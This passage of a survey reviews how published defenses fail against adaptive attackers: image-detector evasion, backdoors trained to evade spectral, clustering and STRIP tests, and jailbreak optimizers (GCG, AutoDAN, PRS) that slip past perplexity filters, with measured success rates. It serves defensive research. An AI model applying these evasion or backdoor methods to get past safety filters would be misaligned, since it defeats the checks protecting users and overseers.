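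Designers also reused attacks that had defeated earlier defenses without adapting those attacks to the new defense. Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating even their own attacks as templates, because someone can build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. They argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, the best such tool at the time, had been run on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It could not be applied directly to detectors.

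These findings help explain why designers who fail to evade their own detector have only weak evidence that others will fail too. A failed attack looks the same whether the defense is strong or the attack is poor, and designers have little reason to keep searching once their defense appears to work. Nobody suggested that the designers had acted in bad faith, and twelve of the thirteen groups replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results.

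All thirteen groups had released their code or supplied it on request, compared with three of the ten in 2017. Every defense in both studies failed, so withholding code had not protected the earlier ones from determined researchers. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any system in use depended on the thirteen defenses, so their results are not evidence about attacks outside research.

### Detection and classification are about equally hard

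Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples has only a limited advantage over classifying them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. The proof treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an image. Such a system is robust at distance d for an image x if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within distance d.

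Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance d/2. Given an altered image x′ within d/2 of the original image x, the classifier first runs the detector on x′. If the detector gives an answer, the classifier returns it. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within d/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class.

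The search must find an input that the detector accepts, because the original x is within range and is one such input. Whatever it finds is within d of x, since the two distances are each at most d/2. The detector is robust over that distance, so its answer must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. One detector's designers reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a distortion of up to 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 75% accuracy at a distortion of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Tramèr applied the check to fourteen published detectors and found that twelve implied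 classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers had mentioned such a breakthrough.

The check can give reason to doubt a detector, but it can't show that one works. The odds test was one of the two detectors that passed, even though two groups had already evaded it. Its implied accuracy was 66%, compared with 79% for the best classifier.

One objection is that unlimited computing power might make robust classification much easier, in which case an impractical classifier with excellent results would be unsurprising. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled this out, but points to evidence that what is lacking is training data rather than computation. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance between an original and its altered version, so it doesn't directly cover attacks such as a conspicuous sticker placed in a scene. It has no obvious counterpart for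 jailbreaks, which need not resemble any harmless original.

### What has held up

Tramèr described adversarial training as the only defense without a mathematical guarantee that had stood the test of time. It teaches a classifier to answer correctly under attack by including adversarial examples in its training:

minimize over θ: the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all allowed changes δ

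Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, y is the correct class of image x, and ℓ measures the classifier's error. The method looks for the worst change to each training image and adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting error. It doesn't depend on a statistic that an attacker could keep within its normal range.

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the results the method's developers had reported, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 47% under attacks that could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Adversarial training also makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Roth and colleagues measured 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for one adversarially trained network, against 96.2% for the same design with normal training.

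Certified defenses have also withstood attacks, because they come with a proof that no change below a certain size can succeed, but their guarantees are even weaker. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified detector guaranteed 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of about 3% per pixel value, and a certified classifier guaranteed 39% against changes half as large. The theorem predicts this near match.

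*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits adversarial training with improving robustness against various attacks. It also describes a newer detector that learns how a network's hidden neurons respond to natural images, and reports excellent results against attackers with no access or partial access to the system. Those results don't show how the detector would perform against fully informed attackers, who defeated most earlier detectors. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested defenses for language models against such attackers.

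## Embedding and entropy tests for poisoned models, 2018 to 2026

The attacks on image classifiers described above change an image but not the network. In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters a model's training data, or the model itself, so that it behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example. Researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a classifier's training data and labeled them as speed limit signs. The classifier then read ordinary signs correctly but took any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign. Accuracy tests don't reveal such a backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

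Some backdoor attackers control only part of the training data, for instance when a company collects images from the public. Others train the whole model and hand it over. Both influence the network that the detector relies on. Someone making an adversarial example has to find an input that gets a normal score from a fixed network, whereas a backdoor attacker can also change the network so that it gives triggered inputs normal scores. Publishing a detection statistic therefore helps a backdoor attacker more.

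### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses a network's hidden states to find poisoned training examples. Only the trigger links a poisoned image to its wrong label, so training should amplify the trigger's signal. The poisoned images should then form a separate group among the training images with the same label.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the hidden state R(xᵢ) of every image with a given label. The defender then subtracts the average hidden state R̄ and finds the direction v in which the images differ most. The detection statistic is

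τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If the defender expects at most n poisoned images, they remove the 1.5n images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose each hidden state is just two numbers. Eight clean images lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and two poisoned images lie at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the images vary most horizontally. Each poisoned image scores (5 − 1)² = 16, and no clean image scores more than 4. A defender who expects two poisoned images removes three images, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

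Tran and colleagues proved that this method separates poisoned images from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poisoned images and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart for the guarantee to hold, and a smaller share requires a larger distance.

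In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Most of the resulting networks misclassified about 90% or more of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same filtering method detected nothing when applied directly to the pixels.

### Activation clustering

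Chen and colleagues published a related test in the same month. It also trains a network on the suspect data. Then, for each class, it compresses each example's hidden states to about ten numbers and uses a standard algorithm to divide the examples into two groups.

The algorithm always returns two groups, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. One clue is their size. When 15% of a class of MNIST digits was poisoned, the groups contained 15% and 85% of the images, while no clean class split more unevenly than 30% to 70%. A more reliable check is to train another network without one of the groups and see how it classifies the examples left out. It usually assigns poisoned examples to the class they originally came from.

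With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for grouping the raw pixels. It also found every poisoned example in a set of movie reviews. Chen and colleagues released the method in an open-source IBM toolbox. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controlled only the data, but said the question needed more work.

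### Models trained to match

Six months later, Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, presented an attack on both tests by someone who trains the model. In general form, the attacker chooses the model's parameters θ to minimize

L(θ) + λ · E(θ)

where L measures the model's errors on its normal task and on the backdoor, and E grows as clean and triggered inputs become easier to tell apart by their hidden states. This is the two-part score of other adaptive attacks, applied to a model instead of an input.

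Tan and Shokri tested the attack on two network designs and two image datasets. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after the defender filtered the data and retrained the model.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to match clean hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0% to 1.5% | 89.9% to 97.3% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 1.9% | 74.3% to 96.2% |

In three of the four spectral tests, the filter removed a smaller share of the poisoned images than random selection would have.

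The evasion term E contained neither detector's formula and used only the assumption behind both, that clean and poisoned examples have different hidden states. Hidden-state detectors of jailbreaks, discussed later, make a similar assumption.

Tan and Shokri gave their attacker more control than the two tests were designed for. In the original procedures, the defender trains the network that supplies the hidden states, but here the attacker trained it. The result matters for people who accept a finished model along with its training data. It doesn't show that an attacker could evade the tests by supplying data alone.

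### Poisoned data that does not separate

Some data-only attacks evaded the tests. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the spectral test on a set of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned but did not visibly contain the trigger. The test flagged 135 images. In most cases none of them were poisoned, although picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the hidden states of clean and poisoned images can overlap when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

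In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent the separation by changing only the training data. They arranged the poisoned data so that the network had to combine the trigger with the rest of the image instead of relying on the trigger alone. They tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10 against the two 2018 tests and two newer ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, that rely on the same assumption.

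| Test | True positive rate, standard attack | True positive rate, two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 13% and 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% and 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 7% and 0% |

SPECTRE caught at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of six earlier attacks. But after it filtered the data from the adaptive attacks, the retrained networks still misclassified 69% and 95% of triggered images. The four tests use different formulas, so the adaptive attacks evidently exploited something the tests have in common. Activation clustering missed every poisoned image in two of the six earlier attacks, even though those attacks weren't designed to evade it.

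One adaptive attack was less effective than the ordinary attack it was based on, succeeding 76.5% of the time with no defense in place, compared with 89%. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when they used many poisoned images. On a set of German traffic signs, the spectral test still caught 43% and 74% of the poisoned images, but it also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean ones.

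*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor detector must assume something about the data or the attack, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a poisoned example from an unusual but legitimate one. Keeping a detector's formula private would therefore offer little protection if attackers already knew the assumption it shared with published detectors.

### STRIP and the entropy of mixed images

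*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that checks each input while a model is in use and needs only the model's outputs. The test overlays the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time. Mixing two ordinary images usually makes a classifier unsure of its answer, but if the incoming image contains a strong trigger, the classifier still confidently chooses the attacker's class.

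If the classifier gives class i a probability of yₙᵢ for mixture n, the detection statistic is the average entropy

H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

STRIP flags images with a low H. Suppose a clean image produces two mixtures, and the classifier divides its probability equally between two classes for one and among four classes for the other. The entropies are 1 bit and 2 bits, so H, their average, is 1.5 bits. If an image with a trigger gets 99% for one class and 1% for another in every mixture, H is 0.08 bits.

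H averages the uncertainty within each prediction, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted classes vary. A clean image whose mixtures all received confident but different predictions would have an H near zero and cause a false alarm.

The defender sets STRIP's detection threshold using only clean images. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the MNIST images carrying one of the tested triggers. It missed no images carrying the other triggers in the main tests, which also covered CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP was not effective against triggers that work only on images from certain classes.

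STRIP's results also depended on the strength of the trigger. Gao and colleagues reported no errors when the trigger was a faint picture laid over the whole image. Qi and colleagues tested a fainter version of the same picture in an attack that was not designed to evade STRIP. At a false positive rate of 10%, STRIP flagged only 14% of the triggered images.

### Adaptive tests of STRIP

Gao and colleagues also attacked their own statistic by training a model to give triggered images the same entropy as clean ones. The backdoor worked 99.95% of the time and evaded the statistic, because clean and triggered images had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean images had also risen to more than 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, compared with an average of 1.11 for an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. A defender who measured the entropy of clean images before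 using the model would notice the difference.

The following year, outside researchers tested STRIP against an attacker who can run code on a victim's computer and change a model's parameters while it is in use (Costales, Mao and colleagues, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). They added evasion terms to the training score, which made the entropies of clean and triggered inputs nearly identical. This lowered the attack success rate from 99.97% to 95.16% and accuracy on clean inputs from 99.12% to 97.36%. By the end of 2020, *HaS-Nets* cited STRIP's vulnerability to adaptive attacks as a known result.

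*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tested STRIP on malware classifiers. Against an ordinary backdoor, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.80, but at a false positive rate of 3% it flagged only 3% of triggered files, no better than chance. Against a selective backdoor, which protects only certain malware, the AUROC fell below 0.49. Gao and colleagues had already reported a similar weakness to triggers that work only on some classes.

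Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off between a backdoor's reliability and its chance of escaping STRIP. They tried four triggers on a model poisoned by one of their adaptive attacks, with STRIP's false positive rate set at 10%. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures, assuming both rates describe the same images.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | True positive rate | Estimated joint evasion rate | Lowest possible joint evasion rate |
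|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Second | 86.5% | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Third | 59.7% | 35.0% | 38.8% | 24.7% |
| Fourth | 25.6% | 5.3% | 24.2% | 20.3% |

The trigger that worked best on the unguarded model was almost useless against STRIP, and one that worked only 60% of the time did best. The estimates of joint evasion assume that fooling the model and escaping STRIP are uncorrelated, but in Gao and colleagues' own tests, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed also failed to fool the model. If the same was true here, the real joint evasion rates were below the estimates.

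### Deliberately weak backdoors

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studied the 2018 spectral test on models that process program code. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (August 2026), Riaz and Yu listed 24 published defenses with the signal each one relies on, and argued that these signals are clearest when a backdoor works nearly every time. They then trained image classifiers with ordinary backdoors and weakened those backdoors until only a small share of triggered images activated them. STRIP and three tests that inspect the model itself no longer identified the weakened models as backdoored under the settings tested.

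A low success rate is less of a problem for this attack than it would normally be, because the attacker supplied the model, kept a copy, and can therefore search privately for an image that works.

Anyone with a copy of a clean model could also search for an adversarial example, so the weakened backdoor is useful only if it makes the search easier. Riaz and Yu found that reaching the attacker's chosen class took substantially fewer optimization steps on the backdoored model than on a clean one. Their method did not need an evasion term for any particular test because it weakened the behavior that all four tests depended on.

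Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Qi and colleagues tested neural attention distillation, which retrains a suspect model using a copy fine-tuned on clean data. It reduced the success rates of their two attacks to 9.5% and 19.5%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to 81%. They had not designed the attacks to resist this method, so it could perform worse against an attacker who had prepared for it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes certified defenses, whose guarantees cover any attack within a set budget, even by someone who knows the defense.

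## Perplexity filters for language models, 2023 to 2026

A perplexity filter examines only the text that a user sends to a language model, whereas backdoor tests inspect the model or its training data. A company can therefore add a filter without changing the model. Researchers proposed the first perplexity filters against jailbreaks in August and September 2023, soon after the attack that prompted them. By October, other researchers had published attacks that evaded these filters.

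### How a filter calculates perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity can also be calculated by multiplying the token probabilities, taking the t-th root of the product and dividing 1 by the result. If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, their product is 0.0001, its fourth root is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.000005 instead of 0.05, the perplexity would be 100.

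Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a strange passage. Suppose a prompt has thirty ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, followed by ten nonsensical ones, each with a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 95, which many harmless prompts exceed. A windowed filter instead calculates perplexity separately for short stretches and uses the highest value. A window covering the last ten tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

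Different language models give the same text different perplexities, so a threshold only makes sense for the model that does the scoring.

### Gibberish suffixes and the first filter

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced an attack optimizer called GCG. GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

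GCG's score measures only the attacker's goal, not readability. Few of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary make sense at any given point in a sentence, so a search that ignores readability almost always produces gibberish, which has a high perplexity. The gibberish was a side effect of the search, like the altered border pixels that made adversarial MNIST digits detectable, and nothing showed that a jailbreak had to contain it.

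The following month, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed detecting these suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas used the code Zou's group had released to produce 1,407 attack prompts in 50 hours on one graphics processor. They scored the prompts with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt that contained a real attack scored above 200.

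A perplexity threshold alone would have caused many false alarms. Among about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The attack prompts were longer, because each contained a complete request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both the perplexity and the length of a prompt.

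On held-out test prompts, the classifier flagged 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, a true positive rate of 99%. The paper's accuracy scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts. But the classifier flagged none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, which consist of normal sentences and have normal perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that their filter would not work against attacks with the perplexity of human text. People had been sharing readable jailbreaks online since 2022, so attackers did not need to read about the filter to exploit this weakness. Alon and Kamfonas also cite a 2020 study that minimized perplexity to make attacks on grammar-analysis programs sound fluent.

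### An attacker who knows about the filter

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, September 2023) tested a whole-prompt filter and a windowed one on five open models. Each threshold was the highest perplexity in a standard collection of harmful requests, so an undisguised harmful request would pass the filter and the model would have to refuse it. At most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one.

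They then simulated an attacker who knew about the filter by adding a perplexity term to GCG's score. As the weight on this term increased, the suffixes became less effective, eventually doing worse than the harmful request alone. At the largest weight tested before that point, nearly every suffix passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed filter, but the attack succeeded only about as often as the request without a suffix.

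Shortening the suffix helped the attacker. At the best of three lengths tested, attacks succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If success and passing the filter are uncorrelated, about 17% of attacks did both, compared with 5% at the original length.

These results were much better for the defender than results for detectors of altered images. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the nature of text, since an optimizer can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts but has to replace a token completely. GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. Jain and colleagues attributed their result partly to weak text optimizers and said that better ones might change it.

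Their test added a detection penalty to the score of a standard attack, GCG. Tramèr and colleagues had found this kind of test unreliable in studies of image detectors. It could show that GCG did poorly at attacking the model and evading detection at the same time, but not that other optimizers would too.

The whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged about 9%. The false positive rate reached 16% for one combination of model and filter. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting about one in ten harmless requests unacceptable.

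### Readable attacks from October 2023

Two groups published readable attacks in October 2023, roughly four to eight weeks after the filter papers. Both called their attack AutoDAN, after DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known series of human-written jailbreaks. Both groups cited the two filter papers and said one aim was to evade such filters.

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds suffixes one token at a time from left to right, the order in which a language model predicts text. It favors tokens that advance the attack and, to keep perplexity low, are probable given the preceding text. Zhu and colleagues also wanted readable suffixes because they can help researchers understand why jailbreaks work. The readable suffixes transferred better than gibberish to models other than the one used to create them.

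They compared their attack with GCG and a version of GCG with a perplexity penalty. Their filter measured the perplexity of the suffix alone, which favored the defender, since a real filter doesn't know where a suffix begins. They set the threshold to flag 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary prompts. The table gives success rates without and with the filter on requests the optimizer had not used.

| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco | Pythia |
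|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 4%, 4% | 28%, 28% | 84%, 84% |
| GCG | 96%, 0% | 96%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 87%, 21% | 87%, 70% | 94%, 79% |
| Zhu and colleagues' attack | 88%, 88% | 89%, 89% | 96%, 96% |

The second figure in each pair is a joint evasion rate, counted directly. The Vicuna results are more informative than the Pythia results because Pythia answered most harmful requests without any attack. On Vicuna, adding the penalty to GCG raised the joint evasion rate from 0% to 21%, and also changing the search method raised it to 88%. Jain and colleagues' evasion term was useful, but their optimizer was poor at satisfying it.

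Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal. They checked this method by hand and found that it overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

Lowering the threshold would not have made the filter effective. On Vicuna, the readable suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary prompts was 126. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

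*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) started from a jailbreak written by a person, had a language model rephrase it, and used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly combine and vary the most successful candidates. The score used to select candidates contained no perplexity term. The prompts stayed readable because they were built from readable text.

Prompts from the full version of this attack had an average perplexity between 39 and 54, depending on the target model. The original human-written jailbreak scored 23, and GCG's prompts scored between about 460 and 1,530. A perplexity filter did not reduce the attack's success. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with or without the filter, compared with 2% for the original jailbreak.

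Publication of the filters clearly influenced both papers. Zhu and colleagues took the weight for GCG's perplexity penalty from experiments in Jain and colleagues' paper on defenses. But the main ideas were already public. According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier attack from 2023 had included a perplexity penalty to make its prompts readable, although it produced prompts of at most three tokens. Liu and colleagues' method needed only human-written jailbreaks, which were already circulating. Even someone who had never heard of perplexity filters could see that GCG's suffixes looked suspicious.

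More attacks designed for fluency followed in 2024, including COLD-Attack, BEAST and AdvPrompter. Later comparisons describe fluency as part of the design of COLD-Attack and BEAST, but fluency has uses besides evasion, so this doesn't show that either attack was developed in response to perplexity filters.

### What evasion costs the attacker

These attacks differ in how they search and how much computation they use, which makes their published success rates hard to compare. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested five attacks on ten models under the same perplexity limit.

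They calculated perplexity from counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text instead of using a neural network. If C(a, b) is the number of times token b follows token a, and C(a) is the number of times a occurs, the probability of b after a is

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. If a token appears 1,000 times and a particular token follows it 50 times, the probability is 0.05. This method requires only a table of counts, gives the same result whichever model is under attack, and shows exactly which pairs made a prompt look unusual. The filter checked windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passed.

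The filter stopped nearly all the prompts from GCG and from PRS, an attack that searches by making random changes. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks to accept only candidates that passed the filter, instead of adding a penalty to the score. The table shows average success rates over the ten models for 300 harmful requests.

| Attack | Designed to be fluent | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
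|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The filter hardly affected attacks designed for fluency, but those attacks were weak even without it. Attackers did better by taking a strong attack that produced gibberish and adapting it to pass the filter. The move to fluent attacks in late 2023 therefore avoided the filter but reduced their success, and most of that loss later turned out to be unnecessary.

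The AutoDAN result also shows how much success rates depend on the test. Liu and colleagues had reported a 61% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while Boreiko and colleagues measured 1% even without a filter. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model standing instructions to behave safely, which Liu and colleagues had left out for Llama 2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does poorly against Llama 2 when such instructions are strong.

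Evasion also costs computation. For PRS against the same version of Llama 2, Boreiko and colleagues compared the filters on 50 requests.

| Filter | Success rate | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Token-pair perplexity | 62% | 1.5 |
| Windowed perplexity from Llama 2 | 62% | 6.8 |

The adapted attack succeeded equally often against both filters, but needed over four times as much computation against the language-model filter because it had to run that model on every candidate. Checking a candidate against the token-pair filter only takes table lookups.

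Boreiko and colleagues argue that the filter that needs more compute creates a false sense of security, because limited compute makes it look stronger than it is. They call this security by obscurity, although the attacker in their test knew exactly how the filter worked. They also criticize Jain and colleagues for reporting low success rates even though the models they attacked had little safety training.

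Jain and colleagues had argued that computing cost is a legitimate measure of security, because attacks on text are already so expensive that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases their cost. The two positions are partly compatible. A sevenfold increase matters to an attacker who has little money and needs a new attack for every request, but much less to one who can reuse a successful prompt. The defense's advantage also shrinks as computation gets cheaper or optimizers improve.

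A stricter threshold gives more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues set the filter to pass 95% of ordinary text instead of 99.9%, PRS had a success rate of at most about 25% on Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues had found no useful threshold for Vicuna, which has much weaker safety training than Llama 2. A filter probably helps more when the model behind it already refuses most attacks.

A strict threshold burdens ordinary users, some more than others. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 test requests into twelve languages and ran them through the filter at its lenient setting. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 26% of the Spanish translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It rejected almost none in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The filter relies on counts from a text collection that is officially English only. The test requests were harmful, but the filter responds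 to wording rather than meaning, so harmless requests in the same languages would probably be rejected too.

### Evading one filter and failing against others

An attack that keeps perplexity low may still fail against a defense that works differently. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their attack with four others on Llama 3. Besides a perplexity filter, they tested a paraphrasing defense, in which another model rewrites the prompt, and SmoothLLM, which makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses.

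| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| I-GCG, a later version of GCG | 15% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Xiu and colleagues' attack | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack was the only one of the four older attacks to get past the perplexity filter. Xiu and colleagues attribute this to the fluency term in its score, which made the suffix look normal. The attack kept about three quarters of its success under the filter but nearly failed against the two defenses that change a prompt's wording.

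Xiu and colleagues ran each older attack for 300 optimization steps, so those attacks might have done better with more steps. Their own attack can get past all three defenses, at least when the attacker has full access to the model. The perplexity filter stopped 13% of its prompts, the most of the three defenses.

### A standard test in attack papers

By 2026, researchers routinely tested new jailbreaks against a perplexity filter. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) lists it as one of three representative defenses. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports success rates of 96% to 98% on three models, identical with and without the filter. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026), which attacks language models that carry out tasks with software tools, the filter changed each success rate by less than one percentage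 point.

These results are weak evidence of how the attacks would fare against a good detector. The attacks produce fluent text, and Alon and Kamfonas reported in 2023 that their filter missed fluent jailbreaks. The filter now roughly checks whether a prompt is readable.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit published in August 2026, ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of attacks written in fluent language. The detector flagged none of them at any of the five thresholds tested. Of the 3,000 attempts, 346 succeeded against the model. Because none were flagged, the joint evasion rate equaled the attack success rate of 11.5%. The audit describes this as a failure of deployment, not of design, because the detector does work on the gibberish attacks it was built for.

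Papers on defenses also set the filter aside quickly. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that some jailbreaks have low perplexity and moves on to other methods. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) dismiss the filter in one sentence, saying an attacker could bypass it by adding a fluency term to the attack's score. They cite Zhu and colleagues and two studies of image detectors, by Carlini and Wagner and by Tramèr and colleagues.

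That conclusion is well supported for jailbreaks, but *Speedbumps* concerns a different attack. Many companies speed up a large language model by having a faster method guess several tokens ahead and the large model check those guesses. The attack adds a suffix that causes the large model to reject more of the guesses, so it runs more slowly. Jones and colleagues did not test whether a fluent suffix could do this and left the question to future work.

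Their results with a different penalty, which kept the large model's output close to normal, give some reason for caution. At its strongest, this penalty removed 66% to 95% of the attack's effect on accepted guesses in all but one of the configurations tested. A fluency term might weaken the attack less or more than that. Jailbreak results can't show which, because a jailbreak attacker needs only one harmful answer, while this attacker needs the model to keep rejecting guesses.

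### Remaining uses

A perplexity filter still catches people who run GCG or similar programs without modifying them. Zou's group released the GCG code, and earlier evidence from malware and bots suggests that many attackers use tools without changing them. Alon and Kamfonas argue that identifying malicious users is worthwhile even when their attacks would have failed. These studies used benchmark requests rather than operators' logs, so it is unclear how often real users send the suffixes these programs generate.

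False alarms do less damage if the filter doesn't block prompts outright. Jain and colleagues suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to a second defense, such as paraphrasing. This lowers the quality of some answers, but harmless users still get a response. They also suggested using the filter to help identify malicious accounts. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends perplexity checks for systems in production.

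Perplexity can also help detect changes to a model. Some services let users adjust a model's parameters with their own examples during use, and *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) describes how this can jailbreak the model. A model that has learned to give harmful answers assigns them higher probability, which lowers their perplexity. The paper's detector uses a private set of 100 harmful questions and answers. It measures the perplexity of the answers before and after each adjustment and flags the user's request if perplexity falls too far. The provider doesn't need to inspect the user's examples. The paper leaves tests against adaptive attacks to future work.

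## Detectors that read hidden states and token entropy, 2024 to 2026

A perplexity filter scores a prompt by how surprising its text is. Whoever runs the language model can also measure what happens inside it as it processes the prompt, and researchers have published many detectors that do this since 2024. Most are based on the assumption that a safety-trained model processes harmful requests differently from ordinary ones, and that some of this difference remains when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing.

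### What four detectors measure

*HSF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports this assumption with evidence from the hidden states of open models. Harmful and ordinary requests formed separate groups in three models with safety training, but not in a model without it. On Llama 2, prompts from six kinds of jailbreak lay closer to the harmful group than to the ordinary one.

Their detector, HSF, takes the hidden states of up to eight tokens at the end of the prompt from the model's final layer and joins them into one long list of numbers, T. A small classifier then computes

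s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · T + b)))

where w and b are parameters that the classifier learns from examples. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. Qian and colleagues trained the classifier mainly on 6,000 harmful requests and 6,000 ordinary ones. An HSF classifier trained for one language model does not work on another.

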